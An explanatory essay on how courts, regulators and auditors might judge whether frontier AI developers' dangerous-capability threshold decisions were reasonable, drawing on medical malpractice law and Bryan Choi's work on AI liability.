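# Judging whether AI risk decisions are reasonable when no standard of care exists

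## What a reviewer of an AI threshold judgment is asked to decide

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are the companies that build the most capable AI models. Before releasing a new model, they test whether it could help someone do severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Each company then decides for itself what the results mean. Regulators and paid auditors have begun to check these decisions, and courts may have to. A reviewer of a doctor's decision would compare it with what competent doctors accept. Testing AI models for danger is much newer, few companies do it, and the people who do it disagree about methods, so a reviewer first has to find a measure of reasonableness to compare the decision with.

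### The decision under review

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) describes the main purpose of these frameworks as keeping the risks of developing and releasing frontier models at an acceptable level, and reports that twelve companies had published one by May 2025. Developers build these frameworks around capability thresholds. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, defines these thresholds in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* as levels at which specific capabilities would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. A threshold judgment is the developer's decision about whether a model has crossed one.

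Larkfield, an invented developer, has promised in its safety framework to withhold any model that could let an unskilled person break into a well-defended company network, until stronger safeguards are in place. Its testers set a new model forty practice break-ins. Given only a plain instruction, the model completes four. The testers then give it a command line and scanning software, let it retry after failures and run it for a day instead of an hour, and it completes fifteen. They do not train it further on hacking tasks, which would take another three weeks. Larkfield's security team thinks the practice networks are easier than real ones and concludes that the model is below the threshold, and the company releases it.

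The score rose from four to fifteen through elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test by using prompts, tools, further training (fine-tuning) or more computing time. Developers intend their evaluations to bring out the model's full capabilities, according to METR's 2024 edition of the same survey. Elicitation matters most when the developer wants to conclude that a model is safe. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not draw the ability out, and the testers can't tell which from the score alone. Larkfield's decision is a rule-out, a threshold judgment that the model lacks the dangerous capability, and it is only as well supported as the belief that fifteen was near the highest score the model could reach. Somebody at Larkfield also had to decide what score would mean that an unskilled person "could" break into a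 well-defended network, because the results of forty exercises don't establish that.

Real judgments are similar. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its coming Astra model, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported that the company was therefore pausing work and slowing the model down. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the Critical threshold, meaning that with suitable tools and access it could find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on "many well-protected systems" without human direction. How many systems count as "many" and how well protected they must be are still matters of judgment, even though OpenAI decided against its own interest.

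### Who does the reviewing

Courts become involved after someone has been harmed. Under US tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, everyone already owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that this duty covers frontier developers without any new statute. In one of its scenarios, which is close to Larkfield's, a company releases a system without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse, and a criminal uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. If a court lets such a suit go forward, a jury decides whether the developer took adequate care. The paper reports little if any case law on companies that develop general-purpose models, so it is unclear how courts would frame the question.

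Regulators can act before anyone is injured. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies can verify the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) adds that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and that the reason to trust the companies at all is that they hold much of the relevant technical expertise.

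Developers may also hire reviewers. Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed with the White House to engage an external auditor by December 31, 2026. The pledge is voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which check whether the company does what it promised in its safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the company carries it out are good enough for the risk. Reviewing a threshold judgment involves both, which makes it hard to classify. For example, Larkfield promised to withhold dangerous models, and whether it kept that promise depends on whether it was right about which models are dangerous.

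Outside evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, can run their own tests. Homewood and colleagues rate these firms high on AI expertise but low on experience of compliance reviews, and rate the Big Four accounting firms the opposite, so they suggest pairing the two. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a fuller form of outside review, in which third parties with deep access to non-public information would verify a developer's safety claims and evaluate its practices "against relevant standards", which would first have to exist.

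### Three meanings of "standard"

The word has three uses in this field, and people slide between them easily.

A standard of care is the level of care the law requires of a person in given circumstances. For Larkfield, it determines how thorough the testing had to be and how cautiously the company had to interpret the results.

A standard of review sets how far a reviewer may depart from someone else's decision. A reviewer who decides afresh looks at the evidence and reaches their own conclusion. A deferential reviewer lets a decision stand if it lies within an acceptable range, even if they would have decided otherwise. American appeals courts decide questions of law afresh, but they overturn many of a trial judge's rulings on how to run the trial only if the judge abused their discretion. A reviewer deciding Larkfield's case afresh might conclude from fifteen break-ins out of forty that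 the threshold was crossed. A deferential reviewer would ask whether a competent evaluator could have agreed with Larkfield. "Standard of review" is strictly a court term, and a jury in a negligence trial owes no deference to the defendant's own opinion. Regulators and hired reviewers still have to choose between deciding afresh and deferring, usually without a rule that settles the choice. The expertise gap that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe is the obvious reason to defer.

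A technical standard is a document in which a standards body, an agency or an industry group sets out how something should be done, such as how to secure a data center or, perhaps one day, how to test a model for hacking ability. It is different from the standard of care, though a court may use it as evidence of what the standard of care requires.

### Negligence and the standard of care

The standard of care is part of negligence law, a branch of tort law. As Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, the plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a real injury. Lawyers often split causation in two, which makes five elements. Factual cause means the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and proximate cause means the connection between them is not too remote or unforeseeable. The plaintiff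 has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. "Breach of the standard of care" is therefore one element of the claim, conduct that fell below the required level. If a thief used Larkfield's model to shut down a hospital network, the parties would dispute breach by arguing over whether a careful developer would have spent the extra three weeks, or would have read fifteen out of forty as a warning. They would dispute factual cause by arguing over whether those weeks would have changed anything. If nobody is hurt, there is no claim, however careless the testing was. Choi compares this to a driver who runs a red light and hits no one, who may get a ticket but has not committed the tort.

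The usual standard is reasonable care, under which a court or jury decides what a prudent person would have done. Because this standard concerns how people should behave, a developer can follow the rest of its industry and still fall short if the whole industry takes too few precautions. For some professions, especially medicine, courts instead apply customary care, which is defined by the profession's accepted practice. A doctor who follows a recognized minority school meets that standard even if most colleagues strongly disagree. Choi observes that reasonable care works well where a community shares norms and less well where opinion is badly split, and cites software development as a field that has long tried and failed to define reasonable practice.

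Customary care and deferential review come from different parts of the law, but the reviewer has a similar task under both. The reviewer decides whether the judgment was within the range that competent practitioners accept.

### Discretion in the frameworks

Many commitments in safety frameworks leave the choice to the developer, so reviewers lack a clear standard even before they consider legal doctrine. Homewood and colleagues collected examples, including OpenAI's 2023 description of its risk thresholds as "speculative" and subject to further refinement, and Anthropic's 2025 statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions on capabilities and safeguards. A reviewer can establish whether Anthropic consulted anyone, but consulting nobody would not break that commitment. The wording also dates quickly. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging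 Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework again in August 2026, and a new version may be tighter or looser.

Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies could replace optional clauses with if-then commitments, so that a stated condition triggers the consultation. They could instead translate each broad commitment into controls that a reviewer can mark yes or no, such as whether the company has named two people to monitor the safety case, reviews its threat models every quarter, or holds a check-in meeting after each release. Another option is to grade the maturity of a process on a five-level scale. In their example, a company that promises to forecast when its models will reach capability thresholds is at the lowest level if it does little or no forecasting. It reaches the third level, a common target, once it forecasts consistently and management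 uses the results.

These improvements mostly make procedure checkable. Larkfield could hold every meeting, file every report and still be wrong about its model, and a reviewer who checked only yes-or-no controls would pass it. The authors warn that if a commitment stays vague, the review may become a box-ticking exercise over wording that covers almost any conduct. They also note that auditors have an incentive to keep large clients, so a hired reviewer who is unsure has some reason to lean toward approval.

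### The argument against meaningful review

Put as an argument, the difficulty runs as follows.

1. Deferential review asks whether a decision fell within the range that accepted practice allows.
2. Without accepted practice there is no such range.
3. Frontier AI evaluation has no accepted practice for threshold judgments.
4. So the reviewer must either accept whatever the developer decided or substitute a personal opinion.

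If the reviewer accepts everything, the review adds only formal approval. If the reviewer substitutes their own opinion, they overrule the people who tested the model, even though they probably know less about it and another outsider might reject their reasons.

Premise 1 ties the acceptable range to accepted practice, but a critic could instead base its limits on the quality of the developer's reasoning, the developer's own published framework, a direct weighing of risk against the burden of precaution, or technical standards. Premise 2 assumes that a field without an agreed method has no limits. It is open to challenge if practitioners who disagree about the best way to test a model still agree that some ways are unacceptable.

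Premise 3 is a factual claim that may hold for some parts of the work and not others. Two sources support it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to, and finds little agreement on the key risks. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. But both are judgments about AI evaluation in general, and a field with large open problems can still have settled views on specific questions, such as whether testers should give a model tools before they declare it harmless.

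The conclusion also depends on there being only two possible outcomes. Homewood and colleagues point out that hired reviewers might instead report that they cannot determine whether the company complied. A jury, however, has to find for one side. Because the plaintiff carries the burden of proof, a jury that cannot tell whether Larkfield was careless has to find for Larkfield.

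## Accepted practice as the measure of care in medicine

If deferential review depends on accepted practice, as premise 1 claims, medicine should be the clearest example. For most of the twentieth century, American courts let doctors set their own standard of care, but did not let other trades do the same. Many of those courts have since abandoned that rule. Even the courts that kept it often face cases in which doctors have no common practice.

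### What the jury may decide

Under a reasonable-care standard, jurors may demand more than an industry's usual precautions. Lawyers usually trace this rule to The T.J. Hooper, a 1932 case about tugboats. Peters (2002) explains in *The Role of the Jury in Modern Malpractice Law* that under a customary-care standard, jurors decide what doctors in the field ordinarily do and whether the defendant did it, but not what doctors ought to do. Because the reasons behind a practice don't matter under this standard, judges often exclude evidence that a customary treatment is ineffective. In 2017 the Wisconsin Supreme Court affirmed a decision stating that customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective". Peters (2024) quotes this line in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* as going further than most.

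Suppose a surgeon sends a patient home without a scan that few surgeons order, and the patient dies of an infection the scan would have shown. Under a customary care standard, the family loses once the jury accepts that few surgeons order the scan. Under a reasonable care standard, the jury can also consider evidence that the scan is cheap and catches many infections, and it can find the surgeon negligent even though most surgeons would have done the same.

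Jurors need expert witnesses under either standard, because they don't know what surgeons do after an operation or what surgeons should do. According to *The Elusive Standard of Care*, the expert has to define the standard of care and also give an opinion on whether the doctor met it. When the standard is customary care, the expert should in theory define it by reporting how colleagues practice, not by giving a personal view of good medicine.

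The "respectable minority" rule protects doctors who follow a recognized minority school of thought. In Graham v. Alcoa Steamship Co. (1953), a federal appeals court approved the dismissal of a case in which the experts disagreed about the best treatment. It reasoned that jurors would otherwise be deciding a medical question on which doctors disagreed.

The rule protects doctors less in practice than in theory. Peters reports, following the health law scholar Mark Hall, that judges typically send these cases to the jury, which must then decide whether the defendant's school of thought was respectable. Jurors can't decide this by counting the school's followers, since a minority is small by definition. They end up judging whether the school's approach was reasonable, which the customary care standard was meant to prevent.

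### Bolam and Bolitho

The main rule in English law allows for disagreement among doctors. In Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957), a psychiatric patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy given without a muscle relaxant. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use one. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors skilled in the field accepts as proper, and the hospital won. The responsible body need not be a majority. In Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority (1984), Lord Scarman added that a judge cannot establish negligence just by preferring one respectable body of opinion to another. In Hughes v Waltham Forest (1991), the appeal court overturned a trial judge who had relied on his own analysis of the risks to reject the medical evidence.

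In Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority (1997), the House of Lords, then the highest English court, limited how far courts must defer to medical experts. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with croup and twice had trouble breathing. The doctor on call did not come, and he later stopped breathing and suffered brain damage. She said that she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, so the case depended partly on whether leaving the tube out would have been negligent, and experts disagreed about that. The Lords held that a judge may find a doctor negligent despite supporting expert opinion if nobody can show that the opinion is "reasonable or responsible" (quoted in isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*). The opinion must withstand logical analysis, which includes showing that the experts weighed the risks against the benefits.

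Lord Browne-Wilkinson expected few expert opinions to fail this test. Timms Law's *Clinical Negligence* recounts that he found the defense experts' view logical, the other four Law Lords agreed, and the doctor won. The test still matters to premise 1, because a judge who applies it examines experts' reasons for accepting a practice instead of relying on their acceptance alone.

Tan (2024), in *Medical negligence and disclosure of alternative treatments*, explains that since Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board (2015) the Bolam test no longer governs a doctor's duty to advise patients. A doctor must disclose the risks that would matter to the patient, regardless of what other doctors usually mention. But in McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that professional opinion still determines which alternative treatments are reasonable enough to discuss. Ruck Keene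 (2023), in *Bolam, Bolitho and Informed Consent*, calls the decision an authoritative restatement of Bolam in this setting.

Doctors decide which treatments make medical sense but leave patients to decide which risks are worth taking. Larkfield made both kinds of decision at once. Whether more training would have raised its model's score is a question for people who know about models and hacking, but their technical skill doesn't settle how large a risk of hospital break-ins the public should bear.

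### Why courts deferred to doctors

Courts and scholars defended customary care mainly because they thought lay jurors could not judge medical methods and because they trusted doctors to put patients ahead of profit.

*Determining the standard of care in medical malpractice* (2002) describes a focus group of 13 physicians and 7 attorneys with court experience, in which the physicians preferred a standard based on customary practice to one based on reasonable care. But the research that Peters collects doesn't show juries treating doctors badly. In studies where independent physicians rated the strength of malpractice cases, patients won about half of the trials that the reviewers thought they should win, between a fifth and a third of the toss-ups, and 10 to 20 percent of the weak cases. Physician reviewers themselves typically disagree with one another 25 to 30 percent of the time. Patients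 also win about half as often before juries as before judges, which is unusual in injury cases.

These numbers are good evidence that jurors do not side with injured patients. They are weaker evidence that jurors understand the medicine, because juries that found for the doctor whenever they were confused would also produce more verdicts for doctors. Still, patients win more often when the evidence of negligence is stronger, so jurors are not simply guessing. In his 2002 article, Peters conceded that no study had compared verdicts under the customary care and reasonable care standards. He also conceded that jurors may be prone to hindsight bias, since knowing that the patient was harmed can make the danger look more obvious than it was.

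The argument that doctors can be trusted to set their own standard has held up less well. Pearson (1976), in *The Role of Custom in Medical Malpractice Cases*, argued that forces within the profession already made doctors attend to patient safety, so courts did not need to add pressure. The Arizona Supreme Court relied on a similar idea in Rossel v. Volkswagen of America (1985), when it refused Volkswagen's request to judge car designers by professional custom, as courts judged doctors. The court said it would give up its power to set the standard only to a group whose relationship with its clients assured society that the group would put protecting the public before profit.

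Doctors don't always meet that condition. Peters cites findings that physicians who own a laboratory or X-ray facility order far more of its tests than other physicians, and that cardiologists who perform invasive procedures recommend them more often than cardiologists who don't. Frakes adds that financial influences shape customary practice. If doctors earn more by treating more, heavy treatment becomes normal, and a court that defers to custom then requires it. Satz and Vertinsky (2025) make the same complaint about prescription drugs in *Customary Corruption*. Manufacturers influence doctors' education, scientific studies and regulation, all of which shape prescribing habits, and courts later use those habits to judge whether a doctor who prescribed the drug was careless.

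Better instructions or better experts could address the doubts about jurors. Biased custom is harder to correct because, when custom sets the standard of care, no one in the courtroom is responsible for asking where the custom came from.

### The retreat from custom

State courts began to abandon custom as the measure of care in the 1970s. In the most famous case, Helling v. Carey (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held eye doctors negligent for not giving a young woman a simple glaucoma test, although specialists in their field did not routinely give it to patients under 40. Peters counted twelve jurisdictions (eleven states and the District of Columbia) that had expressly rejected reliance on custom by 2000 and nine more states that had endorsed a reasonable-physician test, together roughly 40 percent of the states. The Wyoming Supreme Court reasoned that a doctor cannot excuse negligence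 by pointing to others who are negligent in the same way.

Satz and Vertinsky coded cases and statutes by hand and found that custom still plays a critical role in most states, and in many cases a decisive one. The difference may lie partly in what each side counts. Peters also considers the model instructions that judges read to juries, and he cites a memorandum finding that most states' instructions now describe a reasonably prudent physician or something similar, even where appeals courts still write about custom. He admits that a precise count is nearly impossible because many states use conflicting language. For example, Peters relies on a 1996 decision to list Wisconsin among the states that rejected custom, but in 2017 the Wisconsin Supreme Court affirmed the ruling that customary care needs no scientific proof.

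In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved its first Restatement devoted to medical malpractice. A Restatement summarizes the law that judges have made and suggests how to express it, but courts are free to ignore it. Mark Hall, who helped draft the 2024 Restatement, says in *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery* that Restatements have very limited ability to force tort law to modernize.

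Section 5 defines the standard as the "care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances. Usual practice remains relevant, but the test is what doctors regard as competent. A doctor can therefore lose a malpractice case for skipping a step that colleagues also skip, if they all know it is part of competent care. Aaron, Robertson and King note in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) that juries can sometimes override a customary practice that falls short of contemporary standards.

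The drafters struggled over how much weight custom should keep. Under an early version, custom presumptively set the standard of care. Critics, mostly from the plaintiffs' side, objected strongly, and the drafters removed the presumption, although their comments still describe prevailing practice as "usually" competent. The drafters also decided against asking what a "reasonable" provider would do. Peters, who advised the project and would have accepted that wording, suspects they feared that jurors would create their own medical norms. Under section 5, jurors choose between accounts of what doctors consider competent and are not supposed to apply their own idea of competence.

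Each state decides for itself whether to adopt section 5, and it is unclear whether any court has adopted or declined it. The US Supreme Court cited the Restatement on March 31, 2026, in both the majority and dissenting opinions in Chiles v. Salazar, as the American Law Institute's *Supreme Court Cites Torts 3d* (2026) reports. That case was about free speech and Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors, so the Court was not adopting section 5. Aaron and colleagues expect many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

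### When no prevailing practice exists

Doctors can be judged by customary care only where a custom exists, and medicine often lacks one. Peters cites research in Vermont that found that 8 percent of people in one community had had their tonsils removed, compared with 70 percent in another. In Iowa, the rate of prostate removal ranged from 15 to 60 percent. Patients also vary, and for one with heart disease, failing kidneys and an allergy to the usual drug, there may be no similar patient whose treatment could show what is customary.

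When there is no practice to report, experts still testify. They rely on their own sense of good medicine and tell the jury that the defendant's care was or was not "acceptable" or "appropriate". Peters finds that courts in many states that officially follow customary care accept such testimony even when it doesn't refer to prevailing practice. The jury then has to choose between two experts' opinions of what a doctor should have done, much as it would under reasonable care.

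Even where a custom exists, the parties have trouble proving it. An expert may have worked in only a few hospitals and know little about what colleagues elsewhere do. Arthur Hartz, a physician who studied the problem, said in Relias Media's *Physician surveys could be used in malpractice cases* that few physicians know how others practice and most seem to assume others practice as they do. An honest expert can therefore describe a personal habit as the custom of the profession.

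Cramm, Hartz and Green (2002), in *Ascertaining Customary Care in Malpractice Cases*, suggested asking physicians directly what care is customary, and Peters infers from their work that proving a custom could require a national survey. Graber, Hartz and colleagues, in *An Alternative Method of Determining Standard of Care*, tried this approach on a real malpractice case about a patient hospitalized with abdominal pain. They condensed the medical record into a summary of the patient's characteristics and the decisions most likely to have affected the outcome, and surveyed peer physicians about it.

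A survey like this could be used for section 5 as well as for customary care, but it would need different questions. Suppose 80 percent of surgeons say they would have ordered a scan, but only 10 percent say that omitting it would be incompetent. A defendant who omitted the scan departed from usual practice but still did what most colleagues regard as competent.

James Henderson, a torts scholar, made one of the more careful arguments for deferring to custom. He argued that reasonable care is too open-ended a question for a jury, because how much care one patient should get depends on the needs of other patients and on other social needs. Custom would give jurors a more manageable question. But by 1994 he and John Siliciano had concluded that medical practice varies too much for custom to provide one.

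Peters thinks Henderson overestimated the difficulty. A plaintiff usually names one precaution that the doctor failed to take, so jurors only have to decide whether leaving it out was reasonable, without designing ideal care. A reviewer of Larkfield could likewise ask whether it was reasonable for the testers to leave out the three weeks of further training, without first settling how everyone should test models for hacking ability.

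### New treatments and old mistakes

Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein argued in 2008 that judging doctors by customary care deters medical innovation, according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. An innovator departs from custom by definition, so if a new procedure goes wrong, the doctor has to defend having done something unusual. University physicians have often told Peters that it was safer to stay with scientifically discredited practices than to depart from them.

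Peters writes that courts have found ways to protect well-supervised clinical trials, but that doctors who innovate less formally still risk liability where custom sets the standard of care. He expects them to be safer where courts ask whether care was reasonable or competent, because an expert can then defend a new treatment on its scientific merits before most doctors have adopted it. The Restatement has a separate section on agreements between doctor and patient to use a nonstandard approach. Larkfield has no obvious equivalent, because the hospitals that a criminal might attack with its model have not agreed to the risk.

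Deference to custom can also protect a widely used treatment that has never been properly tested. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by radical mastectomy, which removes the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the nearby lymph nodes. They believed that removing more tissue would leave less cancer behind. Trials eventually showed that patients lived no longer after radical mastectomy than after smaller operations. Peters writes that oncologists had been so confident in the radical operation that they prevented such trials for decades, and thousands of women went through it needlessly.

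He uses the episode against customary care, and it is a strong example because a surgeon who removed less tissue took a legal risk that one who followed custom did not. But the episode also counts against the newer rules. Section 5 depends on what peers regard as competent, and for decades they regarded radical mastectomy as competent. A jury applying section 5 can catch doctors who lag behind what their profession knows, but it has much less basis for finding fault when the whole profession is mistaken. A judge applying Bolitho might have done no better, because it was logical to think that removing more tissue would remove more cancer, and only trials could show that this was wrong.

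Premise 1 is therefore too strong, even for medicine. Courts can set limits on a doctor's judgment without identifying a customary practice, by hearing what competent peers would accept and, in England, by checking whether the peers' reasons make sense. They still need those peers, whose shared training and experience allow a jury to give weight to an expert's opinion that a treatment is acceptable. A reviewer who wanted to judge Larkfield this way would have to find evaluators who share enough knowledge to recognize incompetent testing, even if they disagree about the best way to test.

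## Whether AI risk evaluation is work that earns professional deference

According to the argument against meaningful review, deference is unwarranted where there is no accepted practice. Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks courts defer to some occupations because their science is too uncertain for an outsider to say what a competent practitioner should have done. If he is right, the unsettled state of AI evaluation is a reason for deference.

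### Choi's three conditions

Choi developed the theory for programmers in *Software as a Profession* (2020) and extended it to AI in *AI Malpractice* (2024). His reasoning has five steps:

1. In some fields the science is so uncertain that practitioners have to rely on judgment, and competent ones disagree.
2. Because of that uncertainty, some of their work ends badly however well they do it.
3. A jury that sees the bad outcome will find it easy to blame the practitioner, so competent people will lose lawsuits.
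4. Some of these services are vital, and society can't afford to drive the people who provide them away.
5. For those services, courts should therefore apply customary care.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 contain the conditions an occupation must meet to earn professional deference. Choi applies them to other trades in *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics*, a short essay in the magazine Communications of the ACM. Electricians fail the first condition because they largely agree on how to wire a building safely. Barbers fail the second because competent barbers aren't expected to injure customers. Tiger keepers do dangerous and uncertain work, but they fail the third because society would manage without them. An occupation can also lose its standing. Choi notes that courts have begun to second-guess expert opinion about architects and engineers and to hold them to ordinary reasonable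 care.

He rejects the idea that a profession earns deference by being trustworthy, which the Arizona Supreme Court relied on when it refused Volkswagen's request. He writes that courts first deferred to doctors and lawyers when both occupations had little prestige and were fighting among themselves.

The argument has a gap between steps 1 and 5. Uncertainty explains why jurors should not impose their own view, but it doesn't provide another view to use instead. A court could compare a doctor with other members of the same school, but in a field where each company has worked out its own methods, each might be the only member of its school, leaving the court no one to compare it with.

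Choi's partial answer is that customary care would make AI experts testify about their customs, which would bring their practices into the open, and would still allow liability for obviously unacceptable practices. He points out that the Federal Trade Commission and the Center for Internet Security have begun to list the worst practices in cybersecurity, and he wants a similar list for AI development. Such a list would set a minimum standard without requiring agreement on the best method. A developer that released a hacking-capable model without any testing would fall below that minimum. The list would probably not settle Larkfield's case, because Larkfield's testers did a good deal of elicitation but did not do the further training.

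### Computer malpractice in the courts

American courts have nearly always declined to treat computer work as a profession. The leading case is Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital (1992), decided by the federal district court in New Jersey. The hospital was unhappy with a computer system it had bought and accused the supplier of "computer malpractice", among other things. The court applied New York law, which distinguishes a profession from a business by its long formal training, licensing, code of ethics stricter than the marketplace's, discipline for members who break that code, and duty to put social responsibility before money. It reasoned that these higher standards lead clients to trust professionals in a way they don't trust ordinary sellers. Computer consultants had no such standards, so the court dismissed the malpractice claim.

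The hospital had found only one decision that supported its position, Data Processing Services v. L.H. Smith Oil (1986), from an Indiana appeals court. Kaner (1996), in *Computer Malpractice*, put the number of successful computer malpractice suits in the United States at one to five, depending on what counts. He gave the same reason for the failures as the New Jersey court and applied it to software testing as well as development. Tobey, in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, also found that almost all courts had rejected the theory. Choi writes that every court to consider the theory has rejected it, though the Indiana decision looks like an exception.

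These cases are weaker evidence about deference than they seem, because a court that refused to give a plaintiff an extra claim has not decided whether it would protect a defendant who asked for deference. The hospital wanted the professional label because it thought professionals owed a higher standard of care, whereas a frontier developer would want it to stop a jury from second-guessing its decisions. Choi thinks the hospital was mistaken, since a profession's customs may be stricter than a jury would be in some respects and more lenient in others.

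Choi also objects to the list of traits. He traces it to early twentieth-century sociologists who were trying to distinguish the "gentlemanly" occupations from others, and he argues that medicine and law did not have settled systems of education and ethics when courts first deferred to them. AI evaluators have no license and no disciplinary body, so they fail the New Jersey court's test, but under Choi's test whether they earn deference depends on the work they do.

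### The conditions applied to a threshold judgment

*AI Malpractice* is about AI modeling in general, including choosing algorithms, preparing data and testing. Choi considers AI modelers a closer case than programmers, partly because he thinks AI models are easier to test than ordinary software. Developers can set aside part of their data, run the model on it and measure how often the model is right. Ordinary software can fail at any point in the code, so developers can learn little about the rest of it from a sample of tests. Even so, he calls AI testing "not yet a mature science."

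Choi's reason for optimism doesn't apply well to a rule-out. Testing on set-aside data works if those data resemble the data the model will handle in use. Larkfield's forty practice networks are not a random sample of real ones, and criminals will look for the targets, tools and prompts that work best. Choi observes that models often perform worse in the real world than their test scores predict, but a rule-out fails when the model performs better. Threshold judgments therefore seem to meet the first condition more clearly than the modeling work he describes, at least on how much elicitation is enough and what a given score means.

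The second condition is harder to apply. Competent testers will sometimes rule out a capability that the model turns out to have. But a doctor with a dying patient must choose among options that may all fail, including doing nothing, whereas Larkfield could have waited three weeks. Waiting never removes all doubt, because testers can always try one more prompt or train the model a little longer, so any company that releases capable models will eventually make a mistake. A particular mistake may still have been avoidable. Surgeons also know roughly how often a competently performed operation goes wrong, while evaluators have little experience from which to estimate how often competent rule-outs are wrong.

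Whether threshold judgments meet the third condition depends on what counts as the service. Choi wrote in 2024 that AI was not yet essential, since many AI services merely enhanced services that people already had. People rely on AI much more now, and a court might disagree with him today. Yet even a society that depends on AI models may not need Larkfield's next one this month. Testing models for danger is more plausibly a vital service. If honest testers faced ruinous verdicts whenever they missed something, some would stop testing, and the public would be worse off. This argument supports deference to an outside evaluator such as METR, which reports what it found, more strongly than deference to the company that decides to release the model.

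A court could treat the evaluation and the release decision differently. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor who reviewed Choi's article for Jotwell, suggests that customary care might govern some AI decisions and reasonable care others. She notes that even in medicine, courts apply ordinary reasonable care to some errors, such as a pharmacist accidentally filling a prescription incorrectly. In Larkfield's case, a court might defer to competent evaluators on whether the forty exercises fairly measured hacking ability, then let the jury decide whether fifteen successes were few enough to justify release.

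### Strict liability and the example of aviation

Choi does not yet recommend deference to AI developers. He thinks AI fails the third condition, so for now he prefers strict liability, under which whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were. Once AI becomes an ordinary part of life, he would have courts apply customary care where experts cannot agree and reasonable care where they can.

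Unsettled science supports deference only when the work is also vital. If society could do without it, the same uncertainty supports strict liability, which makes developers liable for the harm they cause even if their judgment was sound.

Choi's model is early aviation. In 1938 the American Law Institute's first Restatement of Torts classed flying as an "ultrahazardous" activity, for three reasons that match his conditions. Pilots could not control airplanes as reliably as drivers controlled cars, an airplane out of control could do serious harm, and flying was not yet a common or essential way to travel. Choi stresses that air travel's promise was already obvious, and the law still made those who flew pay for the damage. Strict liability faded as airplanes became safer and more people flew.

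The comparison with aviation supports the first stage of Choi's plan better than the second. He proposes customary care for a technology that becomes essential while remaining hard to control. Aviation became essential, but engineers also learned to make it safe, and Choi's essay lists pilots among the workers whom courts do not treat as professionals. Aviation's history therefore can't show how well the proposal would work.

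Larkfield's model also causes harm less directly than a crashing airplane, since it harms a hospital only if a criminal uses it. Under strict liability, the hospital would no longer have to prove that Larkfield tested carelessly. It would still have to prove causation, and Larkfield could argue that the criminal would have broken in with another company's model. Strict liability also doesn't help a regulator or auditor who has to judge the decision before anyone is hurt.

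Choi sounded less firm later in 2024, in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*. He wrote that strict liability is attractive when a company knows better than anyone else how to prevent the harm, because it must use that knowledge or pay. In his view, strict liability just penalizes developers who don't know how to prevent the harm at a sensible cost. He called customary care "arguably" a better fit for AI because practices are changing quickly and differ among companies and uses, but said that people who think AI is not ready for release should still prefer strict liability. The American Law Institute now has a project on civil liability for AI, which Choi has advised since 2025, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*.

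### Employees, competitors and strangers

Crootof agrees with Choi that strict liability is better for now, and she shows what could go wrong if courts moved to customary care too soon. Suppose someone sued OpenAI over a foreseeable misuse of ChatGPT. A jury applying reasonable care could find that the company should have done more to prevent the misuse or released the product less widely. Under customary care, OpenAI could argue that it did more than most similar companies, and that might be enough to win even if none of them did much. She adds that a judge chooses the standard of care and later courts may feel bound by that choice, so a premature ruling that AI is "essential" could be hard to correct.

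Choi also questions whether courts should trust an occupation to govern itself when many of its leaders believe it can't. Some of the most prominent people in AI have warned that the technology could threaten human existence and have called for slower deployment.

Even if AI evaluators share enough knowledge to judge one another, they may not make the decision themselves. Larkfield's testers are employees, and the company decided to release the model. According to Choi, the law could treat such workers as ordinary employees, whose employer would share liability for their negligence, or as professionals, who would probably each need malpractice insurance. No such insurance existed for AI developers when he wrote. Professional status is an awkward fit for a threshold judgment because it protects an individual's expert opinion, while a release decision also reflects what the company stands to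 earn.

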